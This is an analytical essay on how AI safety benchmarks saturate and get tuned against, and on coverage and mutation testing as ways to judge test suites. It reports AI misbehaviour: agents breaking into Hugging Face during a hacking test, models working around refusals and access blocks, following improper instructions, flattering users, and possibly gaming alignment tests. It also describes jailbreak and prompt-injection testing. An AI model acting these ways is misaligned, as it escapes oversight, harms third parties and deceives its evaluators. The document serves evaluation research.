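A related advantage remains after the rerun. Two chatbots might each fail a fixed 5 percent of all prompts but share only half of those failures. On a suite built from the first chatbot's failures, the first would score 0 and the second 50 percent. The second would look much safer, but a suite built from its own failures would reverse the result. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks, so it probably supplied many of the failures, which may explain part of its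 low scores.

The size of the advantage is unknown, but it should favour newer models, so their declines are especially informative. OpenAI found that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on the Production Benchmarks for threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. Reviewers judged the sexual content to be low severity, and OpenAI released the model with a promise to improve both categories. The benchmarks therefore informed the release decision, but a significant decline did not block the release.

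By April 2026, scores on parts of the replacement suite were also close to the maximum. The next table shows five of the nine categories that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 and three earlier models, again as the percentage of replies that were safe.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Violent crime | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
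| Extremism | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| Harassment | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 |

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's lower score in the hate category and traced it to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The test was at fault, so the lower score did not mean that the model was less safe. Checks like this are useful, but a developer that examines drops in scores more closely than rises will mostly correct the errors that make its models look bad.

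OpenAI's jailbreak suite inserted known jailbreaks into stored requests. In August 2025, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave safe replies at least 99.5 percent of the time in every category. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced the suite with a test in which attackers adapt over several messages.

### The gates for GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by adding a gate before public release. According to OpenAI's Astra card from that September, Astra models now face alignment tests that can block their use inside the company, then a period of restricted use before staff can generally run them as coding agents. A test at public release would come too late to prevent damage by an agent that already had access to company systems.

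OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods as regression tests and runs new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The fixed jailbreak suite for Astra consists of prompts written by attacking models such as GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming agent. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

The split can show whether Astra's resistance is specific to the attacker it trained against. If it is, Astra would do much better against that attacker than against the held-out one, while an earlier model would show no such difference.

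However, all the prompts came from attackers that OpenAI had instructed to break earlier GPT models, which OpenAI acknowledges lowers those models' scores. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique of the release, objects that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the targets, while Astra "gets to 'move last'". Holding out an attacker does not solve this, because a prompt chosen for its effect on Sol may depend on a peculiarity that Astra lacks.

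OpenAI's adaptive test is more convincing, because its attackers work against Astra itself and OpenAI kept them out of training too. Astra passes a test of n attempts only if it resists all n, so a model that resisted 99 percent of independent attempts would pass a test of 100 only 37 percent of the time. Astra did better than earlier models, though the same critic notes that its worst-case score is far from 100 percent. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from the ones it used in training, but it built both, and outsiders can't tell how different they are.

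OpenAI retired two prompt injection suites, Connectors and Search and Function-Calling, because recent models had saturated them. Five months earlier, it had still tested GPT-5.5 on known injections against connectors. Astra's main injection test uses automated attacks from GPT-Red, and OpenAI also trains its models against an automated red-teaming agent of this kind. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests.

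| Injection test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, failures per query | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan, estimated success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

The reduction is much larger on the test that most resembles the training. Partial fitting to GPT-Red would produce this pattern, but the scoring could too. When the attacker has 15 attempts, a scenario that nearly always defeats Astra counts as a full failure, which limits how far the rate can fall. The tests also used different attacks, and Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled. Gray Swan's result is better evidence of progress against outside attackers because OpenAI did not write the attacks.

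### Which alignment tests came after training

OpenAI revised the alignment part of the Astra card six days after publication, partly to clarify which tests it had built after training Astra and so could not have used in that training. The next table shows how often each model misbehaved. For the first three rows, where OpenAI specifies the reasoning effort, it is the maximum.

| Behaviour tested | Built after training | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
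|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | Yes | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access block | Yes | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | Not stated | 52% | 0% |
| Causing harm in simulated workplaces | Not stated | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The message-board test has the same problem as the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised it to bring out unwanted behaviour. If staff kept revising it until Sol often followed the instructions, the finished test would favour any model with different weaknesses.

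Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments appear in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, finds the drops to zero discouraging because they suggest to him that OpenAI suppressed particular bad behaviours without changing the motives behind them. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques in development long before the break-in. Chen also said that the test based on the incident, in which Astra never attacked the planted server, was unlike anything in its reinforcement learning. He agreed that OpenAI should have explained the source of the improvements better in the system card.

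The dates support Chen on one point, because OpenAI built the two tests after training Astra and so could not have trained it on them. But the situations in those tests may still have been familiar to Astra. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, and a model could learn to avoid the kinds of violation that OpenAI detects but still be willing to commit others. Greenblatt has called for independent assessment of this question. He guesses that Astra is better aligned than Sol but games alignment tests more often.

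*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* adds that the largest improvements came on tests that resemble the break-in, and that improvements in more realistic settings were smaller. This is broadly right, and serious flags in the simulated coding tasks fell only by about half. But the article gives the improvement in simulated workplaces as two- to threefold, which is true only when the models were told when to ask the user for confirmation. Without those instructions, the rate of harm fell by a factor of 5.5. The access-block test is also a problem for the critics, because OpenAI built it after training and Astra still failed 19 percent of the time, while a model that had simply learned to behave perfectly on tests would have done better.

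Some defenders of OpenAI object that critics would have treated any result as bad news. The first article's author answers that a fall of half to three quarters would have been reassuring, while a fall to almost nothing suggests that the model can detect when it would be caught. The results on the coding tasks are good news by that standard, and the author says they look more like progress. A score of zero is harder to interpret because real improvement, narrow training and test recognition could all produce it.

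On 22 September, less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it had again updated several alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

### Anthropic's revised suites

Anthropic's simpler tests became saturated at about the same time as OpenAI's. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, the commentator Zvi wrote in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model's single-message tests were saturated for both clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests.

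Since then, much of the change has been in tests with several messages. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said it had updated these tests to keep up with new threats and attacker behaviour. It found Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again reported high rates of harmless replies to single harmful requests, in line with Opus 4.8. It also added a suite on election integrity, where Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8.

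Scoring the old and new models on the same new tests, as Anthropic did for elections, gives a fair comparison at one point in time. Updating a suite under the same name makes longer comparisons harder. If a model matches the score its predecessor got on easier questions a year earlier, it has improved, but a reader who sees only the two scores would think nothing had changed.

In the card for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Models had acted outside the intended limits of a test, which a good score on a stored suite would not have revealed.

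### Why the scores cannot separate improvement from tuning

OpenAI's o4-mini scored 65.8 percent on nonviolent crime in the Production Benchmarks in August 2025, and GPT-5.1 scored 99.0 percent in the table published the following April. OpenAI attributes early gains in this category to training that rewards models for giving safe answers, where previously they learned mainly to decide whether to refuse. This change could well have made the models safer in general.

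Training on conversations similar to the test items could also have raised the score, because OpenAI takes its test conversations from the same kind of traffic that it uses for some of its safety training. The test may also have changed. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its policies, judges and datasets change over time, and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

Testing the model on matched fresh conversations before and after safety training would help separate these causes, as would training a second copy without the relevant conversations. Published scores from successive models cannot replace either experiment, because the models differ in data, size and training methods as well as in exposure to the suite.

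OpenAI came closer to such a comparison when it tested Astra's hacking ability. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes the company as suspecting that contamination partly explained Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of known software flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI then made a new version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than Sol on the new version.

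The results on the new flaws show that memory alone did not produce Astra's lead over Sol. It is unclear how much memory inflated Astra's perfect score, because the new flaws may have been harder or easier than the old ones. A safety suite could use dates in the same way, by testing each model on conversations users had after its training ended.

### An unchanged detector and newer attacks

A fixed suite can become misleading even if no developer trains on it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this with a detector, a small model that labels prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. They trained it on one month of data from early 2023 and tested it, unchanged, on the following nine months. They set it to wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of harmless prompts.

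The detector missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent by the last month. Nobody had altered the detector or tuned a model to it, so the increase came from attack drift. A suite made of the early jailbreaks would still have shown a miss rate of 0.2 percent, because neither the detector nor the prompts would have changed.

Weekly retraining cut the miss rate over the whole period from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent. Each week, the team labeled the new prompts with the current detector, treated those labels as correct, and trained a new detector on them along with the earlier data. Retraining on human labels did no better.

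The method depends on attacks changing slowly. When the detector started with only a week of human labels, it missed 2.7 percent of jailbreaks after retraining on its own labels, compared with 0.2 percent after retraining on human labels, at a slightly looser setting. It also caught only 10 and 14 percent of the prompts that produced harmful replies in two automated attacks unlike anything in its data. A separate monitor, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also makes a model answer other harmful requests, caught 51 and 79 percent. The monitor was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, so the team suggests using the two together.

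Piet and colleagues took their harmless prompts from real conversations, but they had to partly reconstruct the record of jailbreaks because privacy concerns kept them from using a large provider's traffic. They built about 3,000 of their 3,900 jailbreak prompts from archived copies of a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks, favouring those that were popular or rising fast, and combined them with various harmful requests. The 3,000 prompts used only 76 distinct jailbreaks, so the effective sample is much smaller than 3,000.

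The study is therefore good evidence that drift can make a detector unreliable within months, but weaker evidence of how quickly this happens in real traffic. It also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector. Attackers who could see what the detector blocked would have a reason to change their methods sooner.

### Rates in ordinary use

OpenAI can estimate ordinary failure rates from its own traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. OpenAI used an automatic judge to label the replies and estimated that 0.056 percent might break the harassment policy, before any outside filters were applied. On the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.5 failed 17.8 percent of harassment cases, about 300 times that rate.

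Both figures can be right, because one comes from typical conversations and the other from difficult ones. For a release decision, the first helps estimate how much harm users will encounter, and the second helps find weaknesses an attacker might look for. Fresh traffic also includes new kinds of request as soon as people send them, and unlike a test set that concentrates on an old model's failures, it does not favour a new model.

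OpenAI tested the method by having GPT-5.4 write new replies in the same conversations and comparing them with its original replies. The rates sometimes differed significantly, so the estimates contain errors that have nothing to do with the new model. OpenAI calls the method experimental. It also cannot show what users will try with the new model, because the earlier messages in each conversation were written to its predecessor.

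### The GPT-4o update that nobody tested for flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on sycophancy* that several training changes had together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which can favour agreeable answers.

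The update had passed its review. OpenAI's stored, automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. The programmer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the expert testers.

No release test measured sycophancy, so the suite could not detect it. This was a gap in coverage, not overfitting, and fresh items matched to the suite would also have missed it. The A/B test used live traffic, but it measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery.

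OpenAI then scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and included the score in the training reward. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a drop of 64 percent. In early tests on real traffic, OpenAI found that sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

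GPT-5's improvement was at least as large in live use as on the fixed messages. It should have been smaller if training had fitted the model only to those messages. This makes it one of the better public examples of a fix that generalised, although the two measures are not identical and the live results were preliminary. If similar judges scored the training conversations and the live ones, GPT-5 could also have learned to flatter in ways those judges don't detect, and both figures would still have fallen.

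## Adequacy criteria and what a suite covers

OpenAI approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update without a release test for sycophancy. Software testers have studied such gaps in testing since the 1970s. Their main tool is the adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough.

In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a test set whose success would imply that the program contained no errors. As Zhu, Hall and May recount in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), this required a criterion that was both reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if a program that passes one adequate test set passes all of them. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some adequate test set can reveal it. If a criterion has both properties, passing one adequate test set is enough to show that the program has no errors, because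 any error would make it fail some adequate set and therefore all of them.

Researchers soon found that no computable criterion could guarantee both reliability and validity. Having only one is of little use, because every criterion has one or the other, whether or not it helps the tester. If a program has a single fault and no adequate test set exposes it, the program passes every set, which makes the criterion reliable for that program. If at least one adequate set exposes the fault, the criterion is valid. Researchers turned to criteria that guarantee less but that people can use.

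### A fault in ten lines

The library lends books free for 14 days and then charges 10 cents for each extra day, with half price for children. This program calculates the fee in cents:

```
1   read days
2   read child
3   fee = 0
4   if days > 15
5       fee = 10 * (days - 14)
6   end if
7   if child
8       fee = fee / 2
9   end if
10  print fee
```

The 15 in line 4 should be 14. Someone who keeps a book for exactly 15 days owes a fee but pays nothing, while every other borrower pays the right amount.

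Structural criteria depend on which parts of the program the tests run. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, which a single test does here. In that test, a child returns a book after 20 days, and the program correctly prints 30. Branch coverage requires each condition to be true in some test and false in another, so the tester adds a test in which an adult returns a book after 10 days. Path coverage requires the tests to run every route through the program. This program has four routes (10 or 20 days, child or adult), and it passes a test of each one even though it still contains the fault.

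Specification-based criteria start from the lending rules. If the criterion requires tests of the last free day and the first paid day, the tester will try 14 and 15 days and find the fault. Fault-based criteria, such as mutation adequacy, require the tests to detect small faults planted in the program. If the planted change turns the 15 in line 4 into 14, only a 15-day loan gives a different result, so the tester must include that loan and will see that the original program gets it wrong.

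Zhu and colleagues explain that adequacy under all these criteria does not depend on whether the program's answers are correct. The four tests would cover every path even if line 10 printed the fee in the wrong currency.

### Weyuker's axioms

Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, proposed eight properties that any adequacy criterion based on a program's code should have.

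| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Applicability | Every program has an adequate test set |
| Nonexhaustive applicability | For at least one program, testers need not try every input |
| Monotonicity | An adequate set stays adequate when testers add to it |
| Inadequate empty set | Running no tests is never adequate |
| Antiextensionality | Some programs give identical results but need different tests |
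| General multiple change | Some programs have the same structure but need different tests |
| Antidecomposition | Tests can be adequate for a program but not for one of its parts |
| Anticomposition | Tests can be adequate for two parts but not for the two combined |

The list does not require a program to pass its tests, and Weyuker proves that this requirement cannot be added. Suppose adequacy required the program to pass, and a faulty program had an adequate test set. By monotonicity, the set would stay adequate after the tester added an input that exposed the fault. But the program would fail that input, so the enlarged set could not be adequate. No faulty program could then have an adequate test set, which contradicts the first axiom.

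Weyuker quotes the software engineer Myers, who said the two usual rules for ending a round of tests are to stop when time runs out or when the program passes every test. Myers called them "both meaningless and counterproductive". A release gate with no adequacy criterion uses the second rule.

Antiextensionality matters to a developer who reuses one suite on a series of models. A programmer might add a branch to the fee program for loans of more than a year without changing the fee. The output stays the same, but the old tests do not run the new branch. Similarly, a suite that was thorough for one chatbot may miss part of how its successor arrives at the same answers. Anticomposition applies to a chatbot and its filter, so the library should test them together even if it has thoroughly tested each one separately.

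Weyuker also argued that adequacy should not depend on who will use the program, because people find uses for features that nobody expected them to need. On this view, even a text formatter meant only for secretaries needs thorough testing of the features that programmers use. A suite drawn only from typical traffic can likewise miss unexpected uses. Weyuker later added more axioms, in *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria*, to exclude several kinds of unsuitable criteria.

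### Coverage and the number of tests

Coverage is easy to calculate, so many teams use it to estimate how well a test suite finds faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, checked this on five large Java programs, one with 724,000 lines. They built 31,000 suites, 1,000 at each of several sizes, by drawing at random from the developers' tests. For each suite, they measured three kinds of coverage and the share of planted faults it detected.

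Suites with higher coverage generally detected more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection dropped to low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected parts of a program but should not be a quality target. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's review of the paper (2021), most of the predictive value comes from the number of tests.

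Holmes later disputed this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), written with Chen, Gopinath and others. They argue that researchers should not treat suite size as a separate cause and hold it fixed, because developers add tests in order to cover more code, so small suites with high coverage and large suites with low coverage hardly exist in practice. Another 2014 study, of 250 Java projects, had found a strong correlation between coverage and fault detection, and including suite size did not improve its predictions. How strongly coverage affects fault detection is therefore still in dispute, but neither side has shown that a suite with full coverage finds most faults.

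A test also has to detect the fault it reaches. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied AI-written programs and tests. They kept only the hardest fault for each task, 6,066 in all. Suites that met the standard criteria made the program misbehave for 32 to 39 percent of these faults, but reported an error for only 1 to 2 percent. The models had often written their tests from the faulty code, so a test could treat the wrong output as the expected one. An adversarial suite has the same weakness in its judge, because it cannot reveal failures that the judge accepts, however many kinds of attack it covers.

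### Neuron coverage

Statement coverage is useless for a language model because almost the same code runs for every prompt. The activity of the model's neurons, the small units whose outputs combine to produce a reply, does vary between prompts. In 2017 DeepXplore, a testing system for smaller networks, introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a set threshold. Later criteria measure which neurons are most active or how many different patterns of activity appear.

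Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested five of these criteria on four open models in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. Others were impractical because they need each neuron's range over all the training data, and storing the internal states for only 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes. The team started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases or 500 jailbreaks. Under a good criterion, coverage should rise little with the paraphrases and a lot with the jailbreaks in every model.

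In the attention layers, where a model relates the words of a prompt to each other, neuron coverage rose by an average of 3.2 percent with the paraphrases and 15.2 percent with the jailbreaks. The number of distinct patterns among the most active neurons, another criterion, rose by 33 percent with either. The first 1,500 questions had produced nearly 1,500 patterns, so this criterion mostly measured the number of prompts. Zhou and colleagues judged simple neuron coverage and one related measure to be relatively effective.

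The rise in coverage does not show that the added jailbreaks tested a model's safeguards more thoroughly, because jailbreaks differ from ordinary questions in many ways besides being dangerous. Coverage also rose in the two models that had no safety training, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the jailbreaks' unusual templates may be part of the reason.

*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to models that write one word at a time, using nine criteria: four for attention, three for neurons and two for the model's uncertainty about its next word. A neuron counts as covered if it becomes active at any point in the reply. On three open models, coverage rose as the test questions came from more categories, though one neuron criterion had little room to rise on Llama 2 7B because it started at 91 percent with a single category. When the criteria guided the search for new tests,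 it produced failures in 76 percent of cases on Llama 2 7B and 49 percent on Vicuna, compared with 57 and 43 percent for other methods. Most of these tests looked for false answers, so the results apply more to accuracy than to resistance to attack.

### How RACC works

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage only along directions inside the model that seem related to harmful requests. Its three design principles are that adding harmless prompts should not increase coverage, adding rewordings of old prompts should not increase it either, and adding jailbreaks that work should increase it.

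The method begins with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of interest. As the model reads each prompt, RACC records its hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text partway through the network. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the 100 states differ most, followed by the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. RACC keeps 64 directions. A new prompt x gets a score on each one:

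f_j(x) = v_jᵀ(h(x) − μ₀)

Here h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ₀ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts, and v_j is the j-th direction. The formula subtracts the average and measures how far the result lies along the direction. If hidden states had only two numbers, a prompt with h(x) − μ₀ = (5, 5) would score 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 on the direction (0.6, 0.8).

RACC turns these scores into six coverage measures. Three cover individual directions and three cover combinations of directions. For the combination measures, RACC groups similar calibration prompts into 32 clusters.

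| Group | Measure | What it counts, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Single directions | Safety feature coverage | Directions on which some prompt scores above 5 |
| Single directions | Top-k feature coverage | Directions that are among the two strongest for some prompt |
| Single directions | Feature intensity coverage | Bands of intensity reached, with ten bands for each direction |
| Combinations | Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters that contain some test prompt |
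| Combinations | Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions on which one prompt scores above 2.5 on both |
| Combinations | Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with some test prompt more than 8 units from the centre |

Wei and colleagues tested the measures on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using prompts from SorryBench and ORBench, two public sets of harmful requests. They started with a plain suite and added the same number of prompts of one kind or another. The table shows the average rise in coverage across the models for RACC's six measures and the five older neuron criteria.

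| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Rewordings | 1.7% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 17.9% | 9.6% | 12.9% |

The older criteria are badly misleading here, because a tester who used them to choose new prompts would do best by adding harmless ones. Simple neuron coverage could hardly change, because the plain suites already activated at least 99 percent of the neurons. RACC barely responds to harmless prompts, and its scores fell by 4.9 and 9.6 percent when Wei and colleagues replaced harmful prompts with harmless ones.

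This makes RACC useful for cleaning up a suite. In pools where half the prompts were harmless or reworded, ranking by the single-direction measures put 75 percent of the useful SorryBench prompts in the first half of the list, compared with only 25 percent for the neuron criteria. RACC scores are also higher for more varied suites. Among ORBench suites of 100 prompts, those spanning ten categories of harm scored 52 percent higher than those spanning two.

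The evidence that RACC detects effective attacks is weaker. On SorryBench, jailbreaks raised coverage only slightly more than ordinary harmful requests did. In a separate check of the settings on one model, Vicuna, jailbreaks raised coverage less than ordinary requests did on five of the six measures at the default settings, with both prompt sets. The paper's text describes the opposite pattern.

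The 64 directions are also an imperfect guide to harm. Because RACC finds them by comparing harmful prompts with each other, they may capture differences in subject. Several of the strongest directions correspond to subjects such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. On ORBench, the prompt that added the most pairs was a seemingly harmless question about how to protect user data from hackers.

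The calibration set limits what RACC can measure. When Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two harm categories, coverage was 25 percent lower on other categories than on those two. If a library added a new kind of attack to its suite without adding examples to the calibration set, the new prompts might add little to the measured coverage. RACC also needs access to hidden states, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models, and nobody has shown that it works on models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

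### A grid of attacks

A specification-based alternative needs no access to the model. The tester lists the ways in which attacks can differ, such as the type of harm, the language, the family of attack and the number of turns (messages from the user), and counts the prompts for each combination. The library's 200 prompts might be distributed like this:

| Secret and language | Direct request, one turn | Direct request, several turns | False pretext, one turn | False pretext, several turns |
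|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murderer, English | 90 | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Murderer, Spanish | 20 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Plot twist, English | 14 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Plot twist, Spanish | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 16 cells are empty, and two cells hold 138 of the prompts. The library has never included a test of a false pretext that builds up over several messages, in either language, and a pass rate for the whole suite doesn't show this uneven coverage.

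A cell with only a few prompts is not much better than an empty one. By the formula for a clean pass, the upper bound on the failure rate in the Spanish plot-twist cell is 78 percent after two clean answers and 22 percent after 12. China's test-bank rules require at least 20 questions for each of the less sensitive risks. If a model answered all 20 safely, the upper bound for that risk would still be 14 percent.

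Thirty-one risks, five languages, ten attack families and three conversation lengths make 4,650 cells, and filling each with 20 prompts would take 93,000 prompts. To reduce that number, testers can settle for covering every pair of features instead of every combination. The library's grid has 24 such pairs, and its suite covers 21. One Spanish conversation that uses a false pretext over several turns to get at a plot twist would cover the other three. Testing this way takes few prompts and can show whether an unusual combination causes trouble, but a single conversation cannot measure how often it does.

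The grid and RACC miss different gaps in a suite. The grid includes only the distinctions someone thought to list. If nobody lists photographs as a kind of input, every cell can be full even though readers send in pictures of the last chapter. The grid also counts ten wordings of one idea as ten prompts. RACC is better at discounting rewordings, and it can find groupings that the labels don't capture. Its strongest direction on ORBench, for example, grouped prompts about deception that the dataset puts in two categories. But RACC would not show that a suite has too few Spanish conversations unless language happened to affect its directions.

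### Tuned items in covered cells

The library's repair lowered the attack success rate from 7 to 0.5 percent. Coverage is still 8 of the grid's 16 cells because the library reran the same 200 prompts, but those prompts are no longer a fair sample of the attacks in their cells. The chatbot may handle all 90 direct English requests in the suite correctly and still reveal the murderer when a reader sends a new one.

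Zhu and colleagues define an adequacy criterion as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, a specification s and a test set t. The grid uses only s and t, so changing the model can't change the coverage score. Structural criteria also use p, but no criterion of this form accounts for how the developer arrived at p. A suite can therefore get the same coverage score for a model trained on it as for one that wasn't, although a pass is much better evidence for the second model.

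That information matters less for ordinary software, because correcting line 4 fixes the fee for every borrower. A repair to a chatbot may fix far fewer cases, so an adequacy score borrowed from software testing can stay high after the suite has lost much of its value as evidence.

### Recalculating RACC for each new model

RACC depends on the model's hidden states, which training can change, so a developer might be able to detect tuning by recalculating RACC after every repair and looking for a change. Wei and colleagues did not test this, and the way RACC is calculated gives reasons to doubt that it would work.

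Some repairs would raise the pass rate without changing RACC. If the developer adds a separate filter, for example, the chatbot's hidden states, which RACC measures, stay exactly the same. Training can have nearly the same effect. RACC uses the hidden states in layers 15 to 18 of a 32-layer model, so a repair that acts mainly in later layers could change the reply without changing those states much.

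Other repairs would change the hidden states, so the result would depend on how the developer recalculated the scores. If the developer kept the old directions and thresholds, coverage might fall because the repaired chatbot now represents all 200 prompts in a similar way, as things to refuse. But a chatbot that had really learned discretion might also represent them this way. If RACC responds to whether attacks succeed, as its third principle requires, it should fall after any repair that stops them, whether narrow or general.

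The developer could instead find new directions for the repaired model, but some real changes would then not show up in the score. If training stretched or rotated all the hidden states together, the new directions would rotate with them. A version of RACC that sets its thresholds from the calibration prompts would also adjust for most of the stretching. With fixed thresholds, stretching alone could raise or lower coverage even if the chatbot's behavior didn't change.

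A more promising use would be to compare how the repaired model internally represents the old prompts and matched fresh ones. If training had moved the representations of the old prompts far and left those of the fresh ones in place, the repair would probably be narrow. Researchers could test this by tuning one copy of a model on a suite and another on different prompts, then checking whether the internal difference predicts the tuning gap. For a release decision, however, a library that already has matched fresh prompts can measure the gap directly by sending them to the chatbot and scoring its replies.

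## Mutation testing with planted weaknesses

A more direct check than coverage is to put a fault into the system on purpose and see whether the suite finds it. Software engineers call this mutation testing. A copy of a program with one planted fault is a mutant, and a suite kills the mutant if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original. The suite's score is the share of mutants it kills, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original:

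kill rate = mutants killed / (mutants planted − mutants that behave like the original)

The planted faults are usually tiny, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. They may still be useful because, as DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. The paper calls this the coupling effect.

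### Five changes to the fee program

With line 4 corrected, the library's fee program starts charging after day 14. Four tests cover every path, using loans of 10 and 20 days, each for an adult and a child. The table shows what happens when an engineer makes five small changes, one at a time.

| Line | Correct version | Mutant | Result of the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | days > 14 | days > 15 | Survives |
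| 4 | days > 14 | days >= 14 | Survives |
| 5 | 10 * (days - 14) | 10 * (days + 14) | Killed: an adult pays 340 cents for 20 days instead of 60 |
| 7 | if child | if not child | Killed: an adult pays 30 cents for 20 days instead of 60 |
| 8 | fee / 2 | fee * 2 | Killed: a child pays 120 cents for 20 days instead of 30 |

The mutant with "days > 15" contains the program's old bug. Only a 15-day loan can kill it.

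No test can kill the mutant with "days >= 14". It differs from the original only on day 14, when it calculates a fee of 10 × 0 cents, so the borrower pays nothing either way. Engineers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score. The four tests kill three of the four remaining mutants, or 75 percent, and adding a test for the 15-day loan raises the kill rate to 100 percent.

No general method can identify every equivalent mutant, because no algorithm can decide for all pairs of programs whether they always behave alike. Engineers use imperfect filters or check by hand, and each equivalent mutant they miss makes the suite look worse than it is.

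### Do small faults stand in for real ones?

Besides the coupling effect, mutation testing assumes that programmers are competent. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues reasoned in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that if a competent programmer who understands the task writes a wrong program, it will be close to a correct one, so testers need only rule out the wrong programs nearby.

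Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 230,000 mutants with 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they ran the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposes it. If mutants are good substitutes, the suite with the extra test should also kill more mutants. It did for 73 percent of the faults. In an experiment with automatically generated suites, the kill rate predicted how well a suite detected real faults better than statement coverage did in four of the five programs.

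For the other 27 percent of faults, the extra test killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues thought better mutation tools could deal with about a third of these, but for 63 faults they found no suitable kind of mutant. Most of the 63 were mistakes in an algorithm, which developers had to modify or rewrite. Many of the faults that were linked to mutants had only a weak link. When the extra test ran no new lines of code, it killed only two more mutants on average.

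Critics point out that a mutant typically changes one line, while real faults often affect several. They also dispute how much of the correlation would remain among suites with the same number of tests, as they do for coverage. Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests.

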